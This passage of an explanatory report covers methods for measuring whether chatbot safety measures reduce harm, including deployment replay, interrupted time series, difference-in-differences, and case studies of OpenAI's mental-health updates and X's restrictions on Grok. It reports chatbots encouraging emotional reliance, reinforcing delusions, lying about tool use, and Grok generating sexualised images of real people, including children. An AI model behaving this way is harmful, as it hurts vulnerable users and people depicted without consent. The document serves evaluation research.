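| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% → 6.7% | 47% | 10.7% → 10.7% | none |

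For emotional reliance, the August model's failure rate was more than a third lower in the November document than in the October one. The estimated effect of the update barely changed, because each estimate compared both versions within one set of scores. The same method did not give a stable result for the last test, where the October document showed an improvement of nearly half and the November document showed none. OpenAI does not explain the difference. Combining the August model's score from the October document with the October model's score from the November one would have given a third result, a fall of 15%.

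The November document also includes results from live traffic. OpenAI had run A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one, so the same graders can score both over the same days. The tests suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant, the new default model, replied slightly better than the October version on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, with no change on self-harm. All three results had low statistical confidence, and OpenAI warned of wide error bars because the tests were small and bad replies extremely rare.

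GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, failed the offline emotional reliance test slightly more often than its predecessor (21.5% against 18.8%). With real users it did better than its predecessor, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. Few users ever have conversations like those in the offline tests, which are long and already full of bad replies from earlier models.

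Later publications contain little that could update the 65% and 80% figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no increase in undesirable replies in the three areas during online experiments. It gives no rates, and an experiment with wide error bars can easily miss an increase. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that a further round of changes increased safe replies by 16% to 52%, all measured on difficult internal test cases.

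The most useful later rates come from Williams and colleagues, who used the same graders on real traffic from successive models. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, replies that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. Replies that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2, and unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.1 to 3.7. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations, so the 3.5 rate for delusional or manic beliefs rests on roughly seven cases. Chance could explain that rate's rise to 5.2, but it could not plausibly explain the rise in emotional reliance. These rates are for the Thinking models, so they do not show whether the October improvement to the default model lasted.

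### Replaying conversations before a release

Williams and colleagues produced these rates while testing deployment simulation, their method of replaying old conversations with a new model. Before counting anything, they automatically search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list, and add what they find. They then give each category one grader with fixed instructions, and use the rate of flagged replies as the forecast to compare with real traffic.

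The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. All the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about using a tool. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

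Fixing the graders in advance matters most to anyone judging a safety measure, because nobody can then adjust the definition of harm after seeing the result. The researchers also registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly. They revised the forecasts after the release because they had improved the simulation, but they had not yet looked at the real rates.

The registration helped to expose mistakes. In one, someone had copied 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 as the rate at which GPT-5.2 presented invented facts as true. That error had made the new method look better. After it and another error were corrected, the main hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast better than assuming every rate stayed the same as under the previous model, failed. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed between the two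 models, so it was hard to forecast better than by assuming no change.

The method did better when rates changed a lot. It correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (92%), while OpenAI's older test with difficult prompts got 7 right (54%), but 13 cases is a small sample. With small changes included, the method got 20 of 27 right and the older test got 16. These cases exclude emotional reliance because the older test did not cover it. For emotional reliance, the simulation forecast a small fall, from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but the real rate rose to 32.1.

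OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would not hide an 80% fall, which is a factor of five, but it could hide a 25% fall. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was the calculator forecast, which was 1.7 per 100,000 against a real rate of 35.2. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages.

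To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations. Any difference from its real rate had to come from the simulation, since the model and the users were the same. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to messages from the GPT-5.2 period to see how much the change in conversations mattered. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21.

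### What replay could add to an estimate of effect

The study tests forecasts of what a model will write. It does not estimate how any safety measure affected harm, and the researchers did not follow up with users. But the comparison they used to trace their errors could also improve a before-and-after estimate, because it separates changes in the model from changes in the conversations.

Suppose a company retrains a model between August and October, and the rate of undesired replies falls from 40 to 14 per 100,000. It then has both versions answer messages from both months, and one grader scores everything. The results might look like this:

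| | August's conversations | October's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| August model | 40 | 30 |
| October model | 18 | 14 |

A simple comparison shows undesired replies falling from 40 to 14, or 65%. But the old model would have produced an estimated 30 on October's conversations, so part of that fall came from the conversations becoming easier. The new model accounts for the fall from 30 to 14, or 53%. OpenAI could have made such a comparison for its October update if it had kept the August model running and saved a sample of conversations from both months.

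Both versions have to go through the simulation. Comparing the old version's simulated rate with the new version's real one would mix the effect of the retraining with the simulation's errors, which can be large. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that simulated and real rates sometimes differed significantly for the same model on the same kind of traffic. If the errors affect both versions equally, comparing two simulated rates removes them. That assumption needs checking, since one version may use a faulty tool more often than the other.

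OpenAI's replays also leave out filters and other safeguards around the model. The company estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might violate its harassment policy, but expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some of them. Leaving safeguards out is partly an advantage for a package like the October update, because an analyst could replay the same messages with only the new model, then with the rerouting as well, and see how each changed the replies.

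Most of the conversation is fixed, though, which is a serious limit when someone is in distress. A message sampled in October may follow ten replies from the new model, which may already have calmed the person down. Giving that message to the old model shows what it would have written next, but not how the conversation would have gone if the old model had been used from the start. Replay cannot evaluate the break reminders at all, because a reminder can only work by getting someone to stop typing. To find out whether people stopped, an analyst has to compare what they did in the weeks before and after the reminders appeared.

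## How does an interrupted time-series analysis work, and where does it fail?

Suppose a chatbot's rate of flagged replies falls by 1 per 100,000 each week, from 40 to 29 over twelve weeks. The company then switches on a filter, and the rate averages 22.5 over the next twelve weeks. It averaged 34.5 before, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that the filter lowered the rate by 12. But if the rate had kept falling by 1 a week, from 28 to 17, it would also have averaged 22.5, so the filter had no effect on the average relative to that projection.

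In an interrupted time series, the analyst makes this comparison with a regression. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), a standard guide by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, ranks the method among the strongest designs when random assignment isn't possible. It works best when the measure starts on a known date and the outcome responds quickly.

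### The regression, term by term

The analyst fits one equation to all 24 weeks:

Y_t = β0 + β1·t + β2·D_t + β3·(t − T)·D_t + error

- Y_t is the outcome in week t, counting the first week as 0.
- β0 is the starting level, 40 in the example.
- β1 is the weekly change before the measure, here −1.
- D_t is 0 before the measure and 1 from week T onwards. In the example T is 12.
- β2 is the jump in the outcome at the moment of the change.
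- β3 is the change in the slope. If it were −0.5, the rate would fall by 1.5 a week after the change instead of 1.
- The error is whatever the lines leave unexplained in a given week.

The first two terms, β0 + β1·t, give the counterfactual, and β2 + β3·(t − T) is the effect of the measure in week t. In the example, both β2 and β3 are zero. A filter that lowered the rate by 3 immediately and by a further 0.5 every week would have an effect of −8.5 by the last week (−3 − 0.5 × 11).

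Lopez Bernal and colleagues write the last term with t instead of t − T. The fitted lines are the same, but β2 becomes the gap between them at week 0, before the measure existed. For a filter that makes the rate fall twice as fast from week 12, with no jump, that version gives a β2 of +12. Someone who read this as the immediate effect would conclude that the filter had done harm.

Before looking at the outcome, the analyst should decide whether to expect a sudden change in level, a change in slope, a delayed effect or an effect that wears off. A filter that blocks scam texts from its first day should produce a sudden change, which may fade as scammers learn to evade the filter. An analyst who tries every shape and keeps the best fit is likely to mistake chance variation for an effect.

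The projection also depends on the shape the analyst assumes for the earlier trend. The rate can't keep falling by 1 a week, because it would reach zero in week 40 and then go negative. If the analyst instead assumes that the rate falls by a constant percentage, about 2.9% a week, the projected average for the second twelve weeks is about 24, and the filter seems to have lowered the rate by nearly 2. Both curves fit the first twelve weeks well, so the data from those weeks barely help the analyst choose between them.

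### Counts, correlated weeks and slow rollouts

Harmful events usually come as counts, and the amount of use changes from week to week. The usual model for counts is

log(expected flagged replies) = log(all replies) + β0 + β1·t + β2·D_t + β3·(t − T)·D_t

The term log(all replies) is an exposure offset. It has no coefficient to estimate, so if use doubles and nothing else changes, the model predicts twice as many flagged replies. Effects are ratios in this version, so a β2 of −0.69 means the rate halved. The offset corrects for growth in use but not for changes in who uses the chatbot. In the earlier example, where ordinary use grew until the chatbot gave 30 million replies a month, the estimate from this model would still be a halving.

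Lopez Bernal and colleagues demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Their data covered 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with between 600 and 1,100 admissions a month. They used the population as the offset. After the ban, admissions were 11% lower than the projection (95% confidence interval 8% to 14%).

That interval assumes that events occur independently. If they did, a week with 100 expected flagged replies would nearly always have between 80 and 120. But one scammer can produce fifty in an afternoon, so real counts vary more (over-dispersion), and the analyst has to widen the margins of error. Neighbouring weeks also tend to have similar counts (autocorrelation). If the correlation between one week and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further week, an average over twelve weeks is only about as precise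 as one over four or five independent weeks.

Seasons are one reason for such resemblance, and they can also bias the result when one period contains more winter months or school holidays than the other. Analysts correct for this by adding terms for the calendar month or a smooth yearly wave, but estimating these terms requires more than a year of data, and few chatbots stay comparable for that long. For the smoking ban, adjusting for seasons and over-dispersion barely changed the estimate but widened the interval to 5–16%.

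When a rollout is gradual, D_t should be the share of users who have the measure. Suppose a filter reaches a quarter of users in its first week, half in the second, three-quarters in the third and everyone in the fourth, and that it lowers the rate by 8 wherever it is on. The overall rate will be 2, 4, 6 and then 8 lower than it would have been without the filter. An analyst who sets D_t to 1 from the first week will find an average effect of 5 over the month. Setting it to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives the correct effect of 8, but the analyst can do this only if the change log recorded the shares.

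These adjustments don't help if something else changed the outcome in the same week. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest adding a comparison group that the measure did not affect, as in difference-in-differences, introducing the measure in different places at different times, or withdrawing it to see whether the old rate returns. Withdrawal is hard to justify when the measure protects children.

Companies also tend to act when harm is peaking. A sudden surge often fades without any intervention, but a trend line fitted to the surge rises steeply, so almost any measure will look highly effective compared with that projection. This problem arises in the best-documented emergency restriction on a generative AI product, which X imposed on the chatbot Grok in January 2026.

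### The restrictions on Grok

Grok is made by xAI, which owned the social network X at the time. On X, anyone could reply to a post, tag @Grok and ask it to change the picture, and the result appeared publicly in the thread. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok in huge numbers to undress people in photos, including children.

X responded first by limiting image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. Then, on 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to DW, these measures applied to paying subscribers too, and X also began to block some image generation by location.

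The start dates are not entirely clear. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports the paid-only limit in place on 9 January, while Conger, Freedman and Thompson's New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), dates it to 8 January. Belanger's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* (2026) reported on 9 January that free users could still edit images. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the technical measures were not yet working. The two steps were only five days apart, so an analyst who sets T wrong by a day or two can attribute the effect of one step to the other.

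Other events happened during the same days. A timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, records that on 3 January Elon Musk threatened consequences for users who made illegal content. On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Any one of these events could have reduced abusive requests by itself.

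Rediff's *X blocks Grok from creating explicit images after complaints* (2026) reports X's argument that the paid-only limit protected women and children by making abusers accountable. CIR partly agrees in *Grok’d*, noting that paying users are easier to identify and, once banned, find it harder to return with new accounts. But the figures on what happened to the images come from people outside X.

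### Five measurements that do not form a series

For the first of these, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026) collected 20,000 images that @Grok had made for 8,500 users around the new year. A Google model graded them, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. AI Forensics, which published the report, took a second sample two weeks later. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample of 20,000 images from 4.6 million. Conger and colleagues graded 525,000. The most careful later study is Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), from Delft University of Technology.

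| Source | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Images with a person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Photorealistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or sexual situations, or showing sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
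| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Images with people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Image conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

The last column shouldn't be read as a trend, because each team defined the outcome differently. That is why the first three shares range from 41% to 65% even though they cover overlapping periods. The Center's 65% includes pictures of invented women in swimsuits and Fontana and colleagues' 3% excludes them, so the 95% drop between the two figures doesn't measure a change over time.

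Hourly counts have the same weakness. The researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). CIR found 1,641 requests in one hour on 7 January, using keyword searches that missed part of the traffic. An analyst who joined the two counts into one series would see abuse fall by three-quarters before X had restricted anything.

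The Center's estimate of three million sexualised images is good evidence of how severe the problem was. Its estimate for images of children is less precise, because it extrapolates from 101 images in the sample to 23,000 in total, with a sampling error of about 4,500 either way. The Center's data end on 8 January, so they can serve only as a baseline. Its researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photos, so the estimate does not show how many images were made without consent.

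### Did the restrictions reduce the abuse?

Only AI Forensics published shares for the same outcome before and after the paid-only limit. The share in its samples fell from 53% to below 10%. The brief does not give the second sample's size or exact share, but the fall is far too large for chance even if that sample contained only fifty images. The share of such images on the public account therefore very probably fell sharply.

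The cause is much harder to establish. The regression has four coefficients, but the public record has only one point on each side of the change, which is too few to draw either line. Bouchaud's eight days of data, at roughly 2,500 images a day, could have shown a short trend before the change, but the report gives a single share for the whole period.

The second sample also dates from 13 and 14 January. X announced the technical measures on 14 January, too late for the announcement to explain the fall. Either X had switched on some safeguards before announcing them, as AI Forensics suspects, or something else caused the fall.

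A change in who used the feature is one possible explanation for the drop. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the paid-only limit and virtually all of them afterwards. For this shift alone to push the share from 53% to below 10%, such images must have made up less than 10% of verified users' output all along. They would then have made up at least 65% of free users' output (0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%). Such a large difference between two groups using the same feature is possible but not very likely. AI Forensics could test this explanation by splitting its first sample by verified status.

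The jump in the share of verified users is the clearest sign that either measure had an effect. A fading craze would have reduced requests from both free and paying users, whereas a paywall blocks only free users. Free users had made 78% of the images, so the limit could have cut the account's output by up to 78% overnight, minus any images people made after subscribing.

How much it prevented over the following weeks depends on how long the craze would have lasted. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. They report that the paid-only limit reduced the number significantly, without saying by how much. Suppose it was 1 million over the nine days that followed. There are at least three projections to compare that with:

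- If images had kept multiplying fourteenfold every nine days, there would have been about 62 million, and the restrictions prevented 61 million.
- If they had stayed at their peak, the restrictions prevented 3.4 million.
- If the craze had ended and the number had returned to its December level, the restrictions prevented none.

A trend fitted to the surge would give the first projection, which is absurd. Data from before 9 January cannot show whether the second or third is closer to the truth.

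The technical measures changed the account's behavior. Conger and colleagues found that Grok afterwards largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Such substitutions can reduce the measured share of "minimal attire" more than they reduce the humiliation of the person pictured.

### The follow-up that sampled a different product

On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais reported this for Euronews, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, as a sign that the abuse continued despite the new safeguards.

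The 2,000 conversations cannot be a third point in the series because they come from a different product. On the web page for its brief, AI Forensics attributes the material it was still finding on 19 January to Grok Imagine, a separate image and video generator that people reach through Grok's own website and app. The restrictions on the @Grok account did not cover Grok Imagine. Adding the conversations to the series would wrongly suggest that the share had rebounded from below 10% to nearly all within a week.

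They also do not show that users had moved there. Users could easily have done so, since the app still made pictures without a subscription and CIR found that the website did not require a login. But AI Forensics and the magazine Wired had already reported fully explicit material from the website on 7 January, before X restricted anything. In June, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relayed a report that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Without the same figure for December, nobody can tell whether that share rose after the restrictions.

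*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found more activity on three other sites after a large deepfake forum closed, so displacement would not be surprising. To show that it happened with Grok, an analyst would need daily image counts for Grok's website and app from before and after 9 January. A record of how many people who lost access on X began using the website or app would be even better.

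### Later measurements

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave the chatbot prompts about people who had not consented. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 five days later. Chance could explain the difference. Reuters also noted that Grok's public X account was no longer producing such images in the same numbers, which fits the other evidence. Because the reporters chose the prompts, the test does not show how often people asked for such images.

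Fontana and colleagues measured real use by sampling about two million public conversations over 37 days. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and they could analyse 50,041 of these. A model flagged 2,643 likely cases of abuse. One person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The rate is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves.

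The abuse therefore continued after both measures, although X had said the technical ones applied to all users. The rate may also have been higher than 3%. The researchers could not analyse 1,436 conversations whose pictures were no longer available, perhaps because X or the users had removed them. If all of these conversations were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

The rate was a few percent on most days, but it once rose slightly above 6%. A few people could cause such swings, since the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of all cases. Anyone using these data to evaluate a later restriction would have to allow for this, because the effect of suspending those nine accounts could be mistaken for the effect of a new filter.

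The researchers say they cannot tell whether abuse had risen or fallen, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions. A rough comparison suggests that image generation had become a much smaller share of the account's use. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of messages to @Grok around the new year asked for an image, whereas Grok made one in only 2.5% of the conversations from February and March. But the first figure counts requests and the second counts finished images, so refusals and the paywall explain an unknown part of the gap.

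Later reports add no rates. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes explicit material still on Grok's platform in June. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reported in September that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned content. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Evaluating the ban's effect on Grok will again require rates from the months before it.

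X could do the January analysis properly if it has kept daily counts of all images and of sexualised images, split by product and by free and paying users, from several months before the restrictions to several months after. Fontana and colleagues asked X in late 2025 for data to study the risks of Grok, and X refused. The counts for users who were already paying before 9 January would be especially useful, because the paid-only limit changed nothing for them. If the proportion of their images that were sexualised also collapsed by 13 January, the paywall was not the reason.

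## How can people or places that did not get the change serve as a comparison?

The X users who were already paying before the limit on Grok could serve as a comparison group. The change in how many images they made would show roughly how much use would have fallen without the limit.

Difference-in-differences turns this idea into a number. Suppose a company switches on a scam filter in Canada on 1 June and leaves it off in Australia. These are the flagged replies per 100,000:

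| | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (filter from June) | 30 | 18 | −12 |
| Australia (no filter) | 28 | 22 | −6 |

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group = −12 − (−6) = −6

Without the filter, Canada's rate would presumably have fallen by 6 as well, to 24. The filter therefore lowered it by 6, half of what a before-and-after comparison would suggest. The two countries don't have to start at the same rate, because the subtraction removes any constant gap between them.

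### The assumption behind the subtraction

The comparison relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the measure, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in the group that got it and the group that did not. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022), a review of the method, adds a second assumption that analysts often leave unstated: the measure has no effect before it starts.

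Announcements can break the second assumption. Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. The company planned to limit their chat time until then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). An analyst who used mid-November as the "before" period would miss part of the effect.

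Subtracting amounts also assumes that, without the filter, Canada's rate would have changed by the same amount as Australia's, rather than by the same proportion. Suppose Australia's rate had fallen from 10 to 5. Canada's fell by 12 and Australia's by 5, so subtracting gives an effect of −7. But if Canada's rate would have halved without the filter, as Australia's did, it would have been 15 in June instead of the observed 18, so the filter did harm. Roth and colleagues point out that trends that are parallel in amounts are generally not parallel in proportions. The choice between amounts and proportions matters less when the groups start at similar rates, such as 30 and 28.

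The assumption is more believable if earlier data show both countries' rates falling by 2 a month from January to May than if they show one falling by 4 and the other by 1. But even identical earlier trends can't prove the assumption, because it is about what Canada's rate would have done in June without the filter. If Canadian banks began a campaign against scams on 1 June, the trends would have diverged even without the filter.

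Statistical tests of earlier trends can also miss real differences. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated studies of a measure with no effect, in which the two groups were slowly drifting apart. Overall, 72% of the studies wrongly found an effect. Among those that passed a test for parallel earlier trends, 25% still did, compared with an intended error rate of 5%. These studies passed because random noise hid the drift, and the same noise then distorted the estimate.

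*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) reverses the burden of proof by requiring the analyst to show that any earlier difference in trends was negligible. Roth and colleagues also describe methods that allow for some difference in trends. If the two countries' monthly changes had never differed by more than 2 before June, the analyst could assume that they would have differed by no more than 2 in June. The effect would then lie between −8 and −4, before allowing for chance.

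### When the measure reaches the comparison group

A measure can also change the comparison group. Suppose some Canadian scammers use a VPN, a service that disguises their location, to pass as Australians. Australia's June rate is then 24 instead of 22, and the estimate becomes −8. The filter seems more effective because some of the harm moved to Australia. If scammers who worked in both countries gave up instead, and Australia's rate fell to 19, the estimate would be only −3.

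*Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) gives the general reason, which is that subtracting the comparison group's change also subtracts whatever the measure did to that group. Analysts can sometimes argue which way the spillover went. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) cites several studies in which researchers did this and treated their estimate as a lower bound. That would be reasonable for the −3 but a mistake for the −8.

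Regional restrictions on AI products are especially easy to bypass. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimates that the ban raised the share of Italian web searches concerning VPNs by 52.2 percentage points on its first working day. Websites rarely stop people from using VPNs to avoid restrictions. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites with age checks and found that only one appeared to detect VPNs, while two others checked everyone's age regardless of location.

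A comparison group can also consist of content that the measure doesn't affect. To study Google's AI-written search summaries, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compared ordinary Reddit forums with forums for adult content. The summaries had reached American users three months before the start date used in the main analysis, so the "before" period already contained some of the effect. Using the American launch date instead gave a smaller estimate, a 10.1% rise in daily comments, but the same conclusion. For a scam filter, requests for another kind of misuse could serve as the comparison, provided the filter doesn't affect them and scammers don't switch to them.

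### Many comparison places and different start dates

If no single country resembles Canada, a weighted average of several countries may. Analysts call this average a synthetic control, and they choose the weights so that it closely matches Canada's history before the change.

| | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50 | 44 | 36 | 26 |
| Country B | 30 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
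| Half A, half B | 40 | 36 | 30 | 23 |
| Canada | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 |

Neither country matches Canada, but their average does in all three earlier months. The estimated effect is 18 − 23 = −5. Three months are too few to trust the match, because some combination will fit a short history by luck if there are enough countries to choose from. *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) combines the two methods.

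Companies often launch a measure in different countries on different dates, which gives analysts more comparisons but can make the usual regression misleading. In the next example, Canada gets a filter in month 2 and Australia gets it in month 3. Without the filter, both countries' rates would have stayed at 30. The filter lowers the rate by 4 in its first month and by 12 in its second.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
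|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 30 | 26 | 18 |
| Australia | 30 | 30 | 26 |

The usual regression has a constant for each country, a constant for each month and a single effect for the filter. Here it estimates that effect as zero, although the filter worked wherever it was on, because it averages two comparisons that cancel out. From month 1 to month 2, Canada's rate fell by 4 and Australia's didn't change, which gives −4. From month 2 to month 3, Australia's rate fell by 4 and Canada's fell by 8, which gives +4. The second comparison treats Canada as unaffected, even though its filter was on and still gaining strength. Roth and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden" in their review.

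Newer estimators leave out comparisons with places that already have the measure. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters at each date, comparing them only with places that don't yet have the measure, and then averages the effects using weights the analyst chooses. In the example, it would give −4 for Canada in month 2 and no estimate for month 3, when every country has the filter. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess use all the data from places and months without the measure to predict what outcomes would have been in the other places and months if they hadn't had it either. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applied their method to software projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different times.

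Callaway and Sant'Anna's method calculates changes from the last period before the safety measure began, whereas the prediction method uses all earlier periods. Using more periods usually makes the estimate more precise, but it requires the groups' trends to be parallel for longer. In Roth and colleagues' experience, the newer methods typically produce similar estimates.

### An AI writing tool on a petition site

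*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this design to evaluate a Change.org tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The study shows how an outside team can evaluate a feature that a company launches country by country, though this tool is not a safety measure.

Change.org gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada the tool in October 2023. Australia got it in late December, which left eleven weeks for a comparison. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance and compared those weeks with 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool. They found the following:

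- The median petition became 54 words longer, from a starting point of 110.
- Its reading level rose by about one and a half school grades.
- Petitions became more alike, with average similarity rising 23%.
- The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3.

The texts therefore changed a great deal, but the outcomes did not improve. Independent raters even judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, so someone who evaluated only the texts would have expected the petitions to get more support. An evaluation of a chatbot filter could make the same mistake if it examines only the chatbot's replies.

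The finding about comments is less certain than the one about texts. Australia was the only comparison country in the main analysis, so anything that affected Australian petitions in those weeks could have distorted the result. The margins of error may also be too narrow, because standard methods work poorly with so few countries. Corpus and colleagues got similar results from a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India. Neither of those two had followed the other countries' earlier trends closely enough to serve as a comparison on its own.

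The researchers dropped difference-in-differences for the number of people writing petitions because the earlier trends were not parallel. They instead forecast the number from its own history and found no clear effect. Petitions also became longer among people who had written one without access and a later one with it, which makes it unlikely that a change in who wrote petitions explains the result.

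The study measures the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. The researchers estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions by people with access. Comparing users with non-users would have been worse, because the two groups may differ in skill or effort.

This comparison was possible because the public record gives each petition's date, country, author identifier and comments, and Change.org staff confirmed when each country got the tool. But the record did not show which users were given the tool when the company tested it from April to September 2023. The researchers therefore had to leave out those 26 weeks and their 82,504 petitions, which might have been the best data in the study if the record had included each user's test group.

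### What exists for chatbot safety measures

No published difference-in-differences study appears to estimate how an age limit, a filter or a regional restriction on a chatbot affected harm. The closest studies measure how Italy's ban affected work. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which used a synthetic control, found a sizeable drop in output that soon faded as Italians got around the block. Neither study shows whether the ban protected anyone's data.

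Replika, a companion chatbot, removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority acted against it. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found that users' complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot fell significantly afterward. But complaints had peaked in December 2022, shortly before the change, so they might have fallen anyway. The study has no comparison group to test this.

The removal also seems to have hurt some users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that the share of users' posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The first figure is based on only four posts, and the total number of posts roughly tripled, so different people may have been posting. The researchers compared the removal with another Replika update, which helps to rule out a general dislike of updates but doesn't show how the same users would have felt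 without the removal.

Character.AI's age limit would allow a better study. An analyst could compare users aged 17 with users aged 18, who are similar but kept their access. Chat logs would be of little use, because users who can no longer chat have no new conversations to grade. The analyst would have to ask both groups about their sleep, mood and use of other chatbots. The questions should also cover what teenagers lost. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), users say such restrictions took away something that had helped them through hard times.

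False ages would blur the comparison. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that it is easy to sign up to Character.AI with a false age. Some of the supposed 18-year-olds would be younger, and some teenagers would open adult accounts after the announcement. Grouping people by the age on their account before 29 October would at least keep the teenagers who switched accounts in their original group.

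### Holding a measure back at random

Random assignment gives a company a far better comparison group than one that arises by accident. In a holdout, randomly chosen users get the measure later or not at all. In a randomised staggered rollout, everyone gets it, but in random order. In both cases the groups differ only by chance at the start, so the parallel-trends assumption no longer depends on judging whether, for example, Canada resembles Australia.

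The ethical objection is that the company knowingly leaves some people exposed to harm. In their study of Facebook, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) add that unmoderated users can harm others and that malicious people could exploit the experiment. An earlier Facebook experiment on users was badly received. In January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether this changed their emotions. According to *Experiments in Social Media* (2019), no ethics board approved the study, and the researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

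A short random delay is easier to defend. Many companies already release changes in stages, and randomising the order need not leave anyone unprotected for longer. A company may also not know whether a measure helps, and the Replika case suggests that a well-meant restriction can hurt people.

Delaying a measure for some users can also do little harm. The chatbot sends ten million replies a month, of which 40 per 100,000 are scam messages. Suppose a filter halves that rate and half the users get it three days late. Over those three days, each group would receive about 500,000 replies, with about 200 scam messages in the group that waits and 100 in the other. Chance would typically shift the difference by about 17, so a difference of 100 would be clear evidence that the filter works, and the delay would let through only about 100 extra scam messages. The test would need to run longer if a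 few scammers accounted for most of the messages.

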